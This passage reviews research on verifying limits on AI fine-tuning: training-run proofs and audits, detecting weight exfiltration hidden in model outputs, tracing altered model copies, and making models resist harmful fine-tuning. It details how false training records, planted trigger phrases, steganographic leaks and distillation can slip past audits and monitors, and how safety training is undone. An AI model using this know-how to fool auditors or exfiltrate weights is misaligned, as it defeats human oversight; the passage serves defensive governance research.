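Verifying a compute cap or a ban on certain data requires evidence about the training run. In *vTune*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues trace one line of work to a 2021 scheme called proof of learning, in which the trainer kept a transcript much like the one in Shavit's scheme and a verifier re-ran parts of it. The verifier had to tolerate small rounding differences, and later papers, including one by the researchers who proposed the scheme, showed that false records could pass by staying within that tolerance.

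Proofs of training data address the narrower question of which records went into a model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that nobody can reliably tell from a finished model whether it was trained on a particular record. Its method therefore has the trainer commit to the dataset in advance.

Zero-knowledge proofs can verify the training calculation itself. In 2024, the Kaizen system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved LoRA steps on language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update without revealing the weights or data. Proving a step on a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds on an A100, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. Verification took less than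 4 seconds.

That is still far too slow for the small case. If its 100 million tokens were split into 100,000 examples, proving every step would take about 22,000 chip-hours even at the speed of the slowest 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 29 for the training itself. Akgül and colleagues report proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step. They also prove that the trainer respected quotas on different kinds of data. Their simplified arithmetic made the model's predictions slightly worse.

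Re-running a sample of the steps takes much less computation. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the company doing the fine-tuning hashes a record of each step and regularly saves everything needed to resume training. It seals the records when the run ends, before random numbers determine which steps the auditor will check. The auditor restores the last saved state before each chosen step and trains forward from there. The result must match exactly, which removes the tolerance that undermined proof of learning. *ReplayAudit* reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

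Sampling works better when more steps are false. An auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps has a 41% chance of picking a false one if ten are false, but only a 5% chance if one is. To have a 95% chance of picking a single false step, the auditor would have to check 190. One false step can conceal a lot of undeclared training, because every later step can be a correct continuation from the altered weights. Re-running from an earlier saved state helps somewhat, because each check then covers several steps. Another remedy would be to require proof that no step moved the weights further than the declared settings allow.

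Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching false steps by checking steps with unusual reported losses or update sizes more often. The group checked more often included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In tests on a smaller model, the guided audit took 49% and 67% less time than a random one for two kinds of altered learning rate, but 38% more when the skipped updates did not stand out. Another reason these figures are optimistic is that Xia and colleagues set the number of checks knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know.

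ReplayAudit requires the auditor to see the weights and the data. AFTUNE, presented in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers both fine-tuning and inference and is designed to keep the weights secret. It divides a training run into blocks of, for example, four layers and eight steps. The company records the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a protected area of an ordinary processor re-runs them and reports whether the results agree. Re-running a block doesn't require the whole model, so 16 gigabytes of protected memory was enough for a 14-billion-parameter model. If 100 blocks out of 1,000 are false, checking ten gives a 65% chance of finding at least one.

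AFTUNE slowed LoRA training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 16% and produced 115 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 examples. At that rate, 100,000 examples would produce 5.6 terabytes, which the company could delete after the audit. Re-running one block took 34 seconds. AFTUNE can also check individual answers from the finished model. With a 14-billion-parameter model and the largest blocks, recording slowed inference by 8%, and each check took about 15 seconds.

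Like any attestation scheme, AFTUNE requires trust in the processor's maker. It also relies on a commitment to the original model that the company published before it knew who the customer would be. AFTUNE tolerates small mismatches. Jin and colleagues found that in 16-bit inference, ordinary rounding errors could be as large as deliberate tampering that changed the answer, so they recommend 32-bit arithmetic for inference.

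If every step from the registered original to the registered new model passes, the verifier knows all the training that went into that model. For reinforcement learning, the verifier would also have to check how the prover generated and scored the attempts, which none of these prototypes has been shown to do. In the large case, re-running even 0.1% of the work would take about 700 H100-hours.

### vTune's planted examples

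vTune needs neither records of the run nor access to the weights. The customer adds a small number of planted examples to the training data, about 0.5% of the total in the main tests. Each contains a particular phrase at the end of the question and an unusual "signature" phrase at the start of the answer. After training, the customer asks the model some of the planted questions and counts how often the signature appears. A model that never trained on the data would almost never produce it.

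The statistical test assumes that a dishonest company knows how the customer generated the signature, though not the signature itself, and makes the best possible guess. If that guess is right with probability p, the chance of at least m matches among N planted examples is

1 − BinCDF(m − 1; N, p)

where BinCDF is the cumulative binomial distribution, the probability of m − 1 matches or fewer. If p were one in 10 billion, the chance of at least five matches in 50 would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

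Zhang and colleagues tried this on three open-weight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and seven datasets. The calculated probabilities of passing by luck ranged from about 10⁻³³ to 10⁻⁴⁵. The value of p is only an estimate from 1,600 sampled phrases per dataset, but such small probabilities leave a large margin for error. Most models gave the signature for more than 90% of the planted questions, though a Llama model trained to summarize Japanese news did so for only 36%, the lowest rate. The test also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where two GPT models gave the signature every time.

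vTune shows that a company did some fine-tuning on the customer's data. It doesn't show how much, or whether the company used LoRA or full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if half of 50 planted examples must respond, a company that trained on 51% of a 10,000-example dataset would have an even chance of passing. In the main tests only a tenth had to respond, so about a tenth of the data might be enough. Nor would the test reveal any additional training. vTune is therefore of little use for enforcing an upper limit, but a regulator could use it to check that a developer had carried out a required fine-tune, such as a safety repair.

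### When a small change alters behavior

The main objection to limits on ΔW is that a small change in the weights can have a large effect on what the model does. Shang and Chen acknowledge this but argue that harmful modifications, such as removing safety training, tend to be larger, higher in rank or more widespread than ordinary fine-tuning, so limits would exclude many of them.

vTune's results count against relying on that difference. About 50 planted examples among 10,000 were enough to teach the models a hidden response, using ordinary adapters of rank 32. Performance on standard tests barely changed. A rule allowing rank-32 adapters would have allowed these too. The planted response was harmless, but nothing about its rank distinguished it from the rest of the fine-tune.

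Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a model's weights that would produce a chosen wrong output on a single example. That change was still orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors from re-running training. This supports AFTUNE's tolerance for small mismatches, although the experiment did not test whether tolerated errors could add up over a long run. The experiment offers less support for norm limits, which have to leave room for an entire honest fine-tune, because Jin and colleagues did not compare the harmful changes with changes of that size.

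Proofs about the training run have a similar weakness. ReplayAudit, by Xia and colleagues, is not meant to catch harmful data that the company committed to before training. Every step would then match its record, but the resulting model could still be dangerous.

Shang and Chen reply that their proofs are meant to accompany behavioral tests and monitoring, not replace them. The tests must then run on the same weights that the proof covers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this without revealing the weights. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't train the model to do well on them. The developer then runs the model and proves the score. One possible measure is the probability the model assigns to a refusal after a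 harmful request.

Liang and colleagues estimate that proving the result for a 512-token text would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, plus a one-time commitment of about half an hour. A thousand such texts would take one A100 36 hours. These estimates are sums of timings for separate operations on artificial data, so a complete system might be slower. The proof also uses a rounded copy of the weights and a different type of commitment from the one in Shang and Chen's norm and sparsity proofs, so someone would still have to prove that both commitments refer to the same model.

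Combining the two kinds of evidence helps most against changes that show up across many prompts. If a fine-tune removed a model's refusals in general, a random sample of harmful requests should reveal it, even if ΔW was well within its limits. A behavior that appears only after a particular phrase is much harder to find. When Zhang and colleagues gave their models 100 prompts without the planted phrase, the signature never appeared. Those models would probably have passed both an audit by someone who didn't know the phrase and a check on their rank.

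## Copies outside monitored data centers, and tracing altered models

Checks on registered weights can't detect when someone fine-tunes another copy elsewhere. The claim that nobody has ever modified a model therefore has to cover every copy, including backups, files on developers' machines and stolen copies.

That claim gets weaker as the number of copies grows. Suppose 100 copies each have an independent 1% chance of leaking unnoticed in a year. The chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

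Publishing the weights makes the claim impossible to verify. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that developers cannot recall open weights, since anyone can download, copy and redistribute them indefinitely. A license can forbid some uses, but they cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite terms that prohibited this.

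Governments that want to verify such a claim have to act before the release. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, describes several ways to do so. These include structured access, in which rules determine who may run or fine-tune a model, and staged release, which widens access as the developer learns about the risks. NTIA adds that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too.

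### Keeping the weights inside

Access control restricts which people and programs can read the weights file. It has to cover more than the servers, because a thief could also steal backups or compromise development environments, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They cite a scale of security levels that runs from 1, which stops most amateurs, to 5, which could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking organizations. They aim mainly to get from level 3, which stops criminal groups and insiders, to level 4, but an agreement between rival states would need something close to level 5. Scher and Thiergart say that work on securing weights against theft has to start early.

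A cap on outgoing data adds a second barrier, because the weights are a large file and answers are short. But a company can't set the cap below what its customers need. The 10,000-chip site considered earlier would send out 640 gigabytes of text a day, from 160 million answers of about 4 kilobytes each. If the cap were 1,000 gigabytes a day, an intruder who controlled all outgoing traffic could send out the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model in 3.4 hours.

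The cap also has to apply to the whole site, because 10,000 servers could each send a different 14-megabyte piece of the file, an amount that would be hard to notice on any one machine.

### Checking that outgoing text is real model output

An intruder could hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers by encoding them in the choice of words. Filters that look for strange strings or improbable text catch crude attempts, but they can miss a careful encoding that reads naturally. Rinberg and colleagues therefore propose re-running the model. The company logs each prompt, answer and random seed, and an isolated server runs a test similar to Token-DiFR on a random sample of the logs.

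The seed fixes nearly every token, so an intruder has little freedom left. If the verifier would accept any token in a set A_t at position t, an answer that passes can carry at most

Σ log₂|A_t|

bits of hidden data. When only one token is acceptable, that position carries nothing. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding noise left the choice open at only about 2% of positions. With two acceptable tokens at each of those, an answer could carry 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with 17 bits if the intruder could choose freely from a vocabulary of 128,000.

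They tested the method on four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, with 500 prompts. For the largest model, they estimate that less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic could carry hidden data, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. The table applies that figure to the cap of 1,000 gigabytes a day.

| What leaves | Size | Unchecked | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights at 16 bits | 140 GB | 3.4 hours | 28 days |
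| The same weights rounded to 4 bits | 35 GB | 50 minutes | 7 days |
| An adapter with 200 million weights | 0.4 GB | 35 seconds | 1.9 hours |

The second row is probably more realistic for theft, since a thief might accept a slightly worse model to get it four times sooner. A week or a month would still give a security team time to find the intruder. The estimate assumes that the logs are complete, that the intruder can't predict which answers the company will check, and that the data has no other way out.

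False alarms are a weak point. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. If the lower rate applies to single tokens, about one in ten honest answers of 1,000 tokens would still contain a false alarm. The researchers do not settle how a company should combine suspicious tokens into a decision.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest policy, which raises an alarm at the first token that the 2025 rule classes as dangerous. Over 250 answers, this policy raised an alarm on at least 98% of honest streams and missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed.

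Their own monitor adds up weak evidence over many answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain a mismatch that rounding doesn't easily explain. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, and q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The number λ sets how much the answer counts, and depends only on earlier answers. The score does not tend to grow on honest traffic. The monitor averages seven such scores, for mismatches of different sizes, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts and software remain similar to those used to measure q.

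The monitor caught every attack by an intruder without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knew the seed did better, and on one model with 30 billion parameters could leak 0.03 bits per token through 250 answers without an alarm. At a site that generates 160 billion tokens a day, that rate would move 140 gigabytes in about 230 days, or the 4-bit version in about two months. A 400-megabyte adapter would take 16 hours. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise say that their monitor could slow bulk theft but doesn't prevent the loss of small secrets.

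### Comparing a suspect model's weights

If a copy leaves the monitored data centers and someone fine-tunes it, the new file's hash can't be used to trace its origin. A lineage test can show whether a suspect model descends from a known one. When a file fails the hash check but passes the lineage test, the verifier has found an altered copy but still has to rule out harmless changes such as rounding.

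The most direct tests compare weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, and their order is an accident of the random numbers that training started from. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, pair each unit in one model with its best match in the other and then check whether the pairs have the same positions. Their measure for a layer with h units is

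r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

where π(i) is the position of the unit matched to unit i. If every unit matches the one in its own position, r is 1. For unrelated models the matches are random and r is close to 0.

From r, Zhu and colleagues calculate a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated. They tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens after diverging from its ancestor Llama 2. That is 7,500 times as many tokens as in the small case, but fewer than the 1.8 trillion in the large case. It is a larger share of the original training, though, at 37.5% for Llama 2 compared with 12% of the 15 trillion tokens assumed here. This gives some reason to expect the test to work in the large case too, although the further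 training in these models was not a reinforcement-learning run of that size. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

Someone could defeat this test by reordering a model's units, which would hide its origin without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues built another version that matches the two models' units twice, using two sets of internal values that any such reordering should affect in the same way, and checks whether the two matchings agree. This version still found every related pair, and it kept working when they replaced and retrained one layer at a time. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values should be.

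Other tests compare activations instead of weights. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six tests on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models from seven families. All six counted a similarity of 0.5 or more as a match.

| What the test compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly linked |
|---|---|---|
| Weights directly (PCS)\* | 91.7% | 0% |
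| Products of weights that reordering doesn't affect (ICS) | 93.9% | 0% |
| Activations at one layer (REEF) | 100% | 100% |
| Activations along chosen concepts (CREF) | 100% | 97.9% |
| Attention patterns (AttnDiff) | 100% | 71.4% |
| How activations change from layer to layer (TrFP) | 100% | 0% |

\* PCS can't handle one kind of rounded model, so its figures cover 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs.

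The three tests in the middle found every relative mainly because they matched nearly everything. Part of the problem is statistical, since two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 on the usual similarity measure with 200 test prompts and 8,192 activations per prompt. A correction lowered this to 0.001, but independently trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80, probably because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways.

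TrFP, Tang and colleagues' proposed method, measures how strongly each layer changes the activations it receives, how that strength varies between neighboring layers, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. It gave scores close to 1 for six fine-tuned descendants of Llama 2. The fingerprint is under 0.3 megabytes, so a developer could file one with a verifier alongside the hash of the registered weights. To use it, the verifier would need test prompts that the suspect model's owner hasn't seen and access to the model's activations.

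### Planted fingerprints

A developer that expects its weights to leak can mark them beforehand by fine-tuning the model to give particular responses to secret prompts. vTune uses this technique to check whether a company trained on a customer's data. Anyone who knows the prompts can later check for the responses through an ordinary chat service.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 such fingerprints in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with little loss of quality. A developer needs many fingerprints because each may be usable only once. Proving a match in public reveals the prompt, which anyone running a stolen copy can then block.

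Their method picks each response at random from k plausible but uncommon words, so an unmarked model should give the right one at most 1/k of the time. If more than m of M responses match, the probability of a false accusation is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, as in the main experiments, 60 matches out of 100 would put this probability below one in a million. This depends on the random choices staying secret.

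Some fingerprints survive further fine-tuning better than others. Nasery and colleagues report that their fingerprints outlast two older designs after standard fine-tuning. In tests in *DNF* (2026), fine-tuning erased one design completely, while another, called IF, still worked 100% of the time. *KinGuard* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning erased one design, but it found that a version of IF was unreliable after LoRA training on 6,000 to 52,000 examples. Those runs are small, so developers can't assume that a fingerprint will last without testing it against the kind of fine-tuning they expect.

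### When only the answers are available

A verifier often can't see a suspect model's weights, only its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one model was derived from another by checking if their outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models usually are. Across more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, they found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the links they reported were correct.

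*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. It selects 40 questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives, then checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. In one example, a fine-tuned relative matched the original's answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated ones.

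At the same false-positive rate, the method from Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4%. Much of the difference came from formatting, because many of the original models received plain text while the suspects received chat-style prompts. When every model received plain text, the older method ranked pairs slightly better overall, with an AUC of 0.988 against 0.965. A real service would probably add its own chat format, so the mixed-format comparison seems closer to practice. Stemma's designers did not test what happens when an owner deliberately changes a model's answers to avoid detection.

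A 1% error rate is also too high for searching the internet. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Testing all of them against one original would wrongly flag about 2,000.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers much stronger control over false accusations. Language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled its training data, an unrelated model should not show this pattern for the developer's order. The test measures how well the suspect model predicts each training example and correlates this with the example's place in that order. The correlation is only 0.001 to 0.1, but with enough examples it can be clearly distinguished from chance.

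The test was run on more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six. A verifier could test 200,000 models at that threshold and expect about 0.002 false accusations. Fine-tuning had made three of the hardest models to detect much worse at predicting text. The test needs 100,000 to 5 million tokens of queries, and the developer has to disclose the order of at least some of its training data.

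### No suspect, or no shared weights

All these tests require either the model's weights or a service to query, and a verifier has neither if someone fine-tunes a stolen model and keeps it on a private machine. Sometimes the model's text appears in public, and Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from text alone. One of their methods needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a typical social media account provides. The other worked with as few as 320 tokens on very small models, but it requires retraining copies of the original on reshuffled data. It could no longer identify the suspect model once that model had been fine-tuned on about 1% as much data as the original was trained on. If the same held for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit would be about 150 billion tokens, so the test could still work after a small amount of fine-tuning but not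 after a large amount.

Training a new model on another model's answers, known as distillation, avoids copying weights. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. By that definition, a weight test that finds no relationship is correct, even though the new model may have acquired much of what made the original worth controlling. A test that compares the models' answers might detect similarities, but these wouldn't prove that anyone had copied the weights.

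Checks on outgoing text don't help either, because the answers used for distillation are genuine model output. A ban on altering a model therefore doesn't cover distillation unless the drafters add a separate rule against it. Chip monitoring might detect a new model trained from scratch, since that takes a very large run. But a developer could instead fine-tune an existing open-weight model on 100 million tokens of the restricted model's answers. That run would be no bigger than the small case, and a lineage test would trace the result to the open-weight model, whose license may well permit the change.

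## Models built to resist fine-tuning

Once someone has a copy of a model on a private machine, a verifier may never learn what they do with it. But before release, the developer can try to build a model on which forbidden fine-tuning fails or costs much more. Researchers call this property tamper resistance. If it worked well enough, enforcing limits on fine-tuning would depend less on catching violations.

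Tamper resistance is meant to prevent fine-tuning, but it yields no evidence of compliance. A verifier who hears of no altered copies can't tell whether nobody tried to make one or somebody succeeded in private. The verifier can only check beforehand that the registered weights are the resistant version and test how much training they withstand. Most methods also protect only one property, such as a model's ignorance of dangerous biology or its refusal of harmful requests. They would not stop a lab from using a reinforcement-learning run like the large case to make a model more capable in general.

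### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Safety training after pre-training mostly suppresses a model's knowledge without removing it, so a little more training can bring it back. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge at all. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed documents that contained two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did poorly on questions about such threats but matched an unfiltered model on everything else the team tested.

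O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights) on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the added safeguards. This matters because users often weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally.

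Filtering limits only what a model learns from its training data. The filtered models could still answer questions about a biology paper when given its text. An added safeguard reduced this ability, but no tested combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning when the model was also given reference material.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later found much less resistance in the strongly filtered model. With one choice of fine-tuning settings, the model passed 60% on a public biology test in about 126 steps. With a gentler setting, it was still at 48% after 510, so a step count means little without the settings used. The 60% score is strange because O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on the same test. The filtered model probably overtook it so quickly by learning something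 about how to answer the test's multiple-choice questions, an effect O'Brien and colleagues also suspected in one of their own experiments.

Filtering whole documents also removes harmless text and misses short dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared this with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a capability. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the token filter took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, while undoing a document filter took 1.5 times as many.

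Rathi and Radford also report a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that the filtered model had learned medicine about as well as an unfiltered model would with one 7,000th of the pre-training compute. The figure doesn't measure the compute needed to undo the filter, because fine-tuning can close that gap with far less compute than pre-training would need.

The clearest figures for the cost of restoring a capability come from biology models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict missing parts of protein sequences. The models got worse at viral proteins but stayed about as good at other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on the removed sequences made it as good as an unfiltered one after 1.4e19 to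 2.4e19 FLOP. That much compute costs $47 to $79 in rented H100 time and is at most 57% of the compute in the small case. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the data, though most protein data is public.

Smaller models took less compute to restore, with one of 650 million parameters needing 4.1e18 to 4.6e18 FLOP. Studies disagree on whether larger models are relatively harder to restore. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took a growing share of the original training tokens as models got bigger, while Rathi and Radford found that it took a shrinking share of the original compute. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens.

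Other researchers let the model learn the dangerous material but confine it to a part that they can remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add modules to the network and steer what it learns about each sensitive subject into one of them. A developer could release the model without a module and keep the complete version for vetted users. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked nearly as well as filtering the data, and the lost knowledge was harder to restore by fine-tuning than knowledge removed by unlearning. A related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) left a model about as good at biology as a normal one trained with 1% of the compute, while filtering left it as good as one trained with 4–5%. The method also reduced the model's general knowledge by as much as a 5% cut in training compute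 would.

### Training against simulated attacks

A developer can also rehearse the attack during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) set the pattern with a method called TAR. The aim has two levels, one inside the other:

minimize L_safe(A(θ)) over θ, while keeping U(θ) ≥ u

A(θ) = the weights reached by minimizing L_harm, starting from θ

Here θ is the set of weights the developer will release. In the inner problem, a simulated attacker starts from θ and fine-tunes on harmful examples, which lowers the error L_harm and produces the altered weights A(θ). In the outer problem, the developer adjusts θ so that the altered model still gives safe answers, as measured by a low L_safe. The condition on U keeps the released model useful.

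The difficulty is the cost of the inner problem. In principle, the developer has to simulate a new attack after every adjustment, so TAR and its successors simulated short ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a cheaper method called PATCHER. It simulates a long attack once, records the total change in the weights, δ = A(θ) − θ, and reuses that change for many adjustments. The developer then minimizes

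α L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_safe(θ)

The first term asks for safe answers after the attack and the second for safe answers before it, with α setting the balance.

In the main test, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning on one harmful dataset raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded to 18% with PATCHER, 56% with ordinary safety training and 91% with TAR. On a different dataset, PATCHER did only slightly better than ordinary training, at 71% compared with 76%. The mathematical analysis behind PATCHER also indicates that the developer's estimate of how to adjust the weights gets less reliable as the real attack runs longer than the simulated one, and the attacker decides how long to train.

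### Making a model hard to train

Some methods try to make the model a poor starting point for learning chosen tasks, rather than simulating attacks on it. Two early examples, both from 2024, are RepNoise and IMMA. RepNoise trains a language model so that harmful prompts produce something close to random noise in its inner layers, and IMMA does something similar for image generators. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, IMMA cut nudity in a fine-tuned image model's output by more than half, but it did not stop the model from relearning a forbidden artist's style.

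Rosati and colleagues explain many such methods as attempts to slow training down. Training moves the weights downhill on an error surface, and the largest safe step is roughly

η = 1/L

where L measures how sharply the surface curves. If the developer makes L 10,000 times larger, each step has to be 10,000 times smaller. Steps that small can disappear in rounding, while larger ones wreck the model. Their own method, SpecDef, rescales a few layers to raise L and compensates elsewhere, so the model's answers stay practically the same. It takes seconds to apply. At strong settings, the standard training runs they tried on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ruined the model before it relearned the restricted material.

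SpecDef blocks useful fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning. It would suit a rule that bans all changes to a model, but not one that permits some, and it would hinder safety repairs.

SpecDef also doesn't hold against an expert. Rosati and colleagues prove that someone who understands the method can restore normal training speed by accepting a proportionally larger model. The proof covers a broad class of methods that slow training, including ones nobody has invented yet. They recommend SpecDef only against accidental misuse and look to other kinds of methods for security. Data filtering may be one, since it leaves a model with more to learn rather than slowing its training.

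### How defenses did on TamperBench

Developers of defenses usually choose their own attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. As a result, they often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best of these defenses last several hundred steps when other researchers attack them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues first released as a preprint in 2025.

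TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues that broke the safety training of all 21 models, applies the same tests to every defense. Two of its eight kinds of fine-tuning use harmless data, to represent accidents, and six use harmful data in different forms. Answers get a higher harmfulness score for being specific and convincing as well as for complying. A separate set of 560 exam-style questions checks that the model still works, because a broken model can appear to comply without being useful to an attacker.

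Fine-tuning that borrows from jailbreak prompts was usually the most damaging attack, with an average score of 0.84. Training an adapter was almost as effective as changing all the weights (0.81 against 0.82). Larger models were no safer. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defenses into three models of about 8 billion parameters. The table ranks the defenses by how much they reduced average harmfulness under malicious attacks without ruining the model.

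| Defense | Harmfulness after malicious attacks | Effect on the model before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on one model, no improvement on the other two | A version released by its inventors scored 18% on the exam questions, against 45% without the defense |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on the two chat models | Varied |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or more on Llama models | Exam scores on Llama fell from 38–46% to 7–9% |

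TAR made the model slightly more resistant but removed much of its ability, so it is hard to call it the best defense. Defenses did better against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data. After tuning, Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. These methods may therefore protect a model when a company's training data is slightly contaminated, but they fail against a deliberate attacker.

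TamperBench covers defenses that preserve refusals. Hossain and colleagues did not test data filtering, so their ranking leaves out the method with the best results elsewhere.

Developers rarely publish tests of tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six families mentioned screening training data for safety, none mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with results from tampering tests. Some developers may have run tests without reporting them, but a regulator who wanted to rely on a model's resistance would have had published evidence for only one of the ten families.

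### Analysis: resistance and the smallest visible run

The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure for a verifier, because the compute each step takes depends on the model and on how much text the step uses. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars." The total compute needed to restore the capability is more useful, because it can be compared with what chip monitoring can detect. None of these studies makes that comparison, so what follows is inferred from their figures.

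The table compares each defense with 1e22 FLOP, roughly the compute a verifier would miss in a month at a site with 10,000 H100s if it accounted for 99.9% of the chip-hours. This figure favors the defenses, because a verifier that accounted for less would miss more. The step counts assume about 30,500 tokens per step, as in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

| Model and defense | FLOP to undo the defense | H100-hours at 4e14 FLOP per second | Share of 1e22 FLOP |
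|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, safeguard that lasts 500 steps | 7e17 | 0.5 | 1/14,000 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, filtered data (O'Brien and colleagues) | 1.3e19 | 9 | 1/800 |
| 3 billion parameters, filtered protein data (Maiwald and colleagues) | 1.4e19 to 2.4e19 | 10 to 17 | 1/700 to 1/400 |
| 70 billion parameters, if 305 million tokens were still enough | 1.3e20 | 89 | 1/80 |

The second row is based on 305 million tokens, which Maiwald and colleagues treat as all the training needed to undo the filter. If the 126 steps in the test by Rosati and colleagues were a better guide, undoing it would take about 1.6e17 FLOP, or seven minutes on one chip.

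None of these defenses comes close to making an attack detectable by compute accounting. Raising the compute an attack needs from half a chip-hour to 89 chip-hours doesn't help a verifier who can't detect anything under 7,000. Resistance would start to help a hardware regime only if it raised the requirement above that level, because the missing chip-hours would then show up in the accounting. A current sensor on the chip running the attack could detect a much shorter run, but an attacker with downloaded weights can use a chip that has no sensor.

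To withstand 1e22 FLOP of fine-tuning on a 70-billion-parameter model, a defense would have to resist 24 billion tokens, about 80 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. Their attack made two passes through roughly 150 million tokens of specialist text. An attacker who needed billions of tokens might run short of relevant text before running short of chips, but might make up the difference by repeating the same text or generating more with another model.

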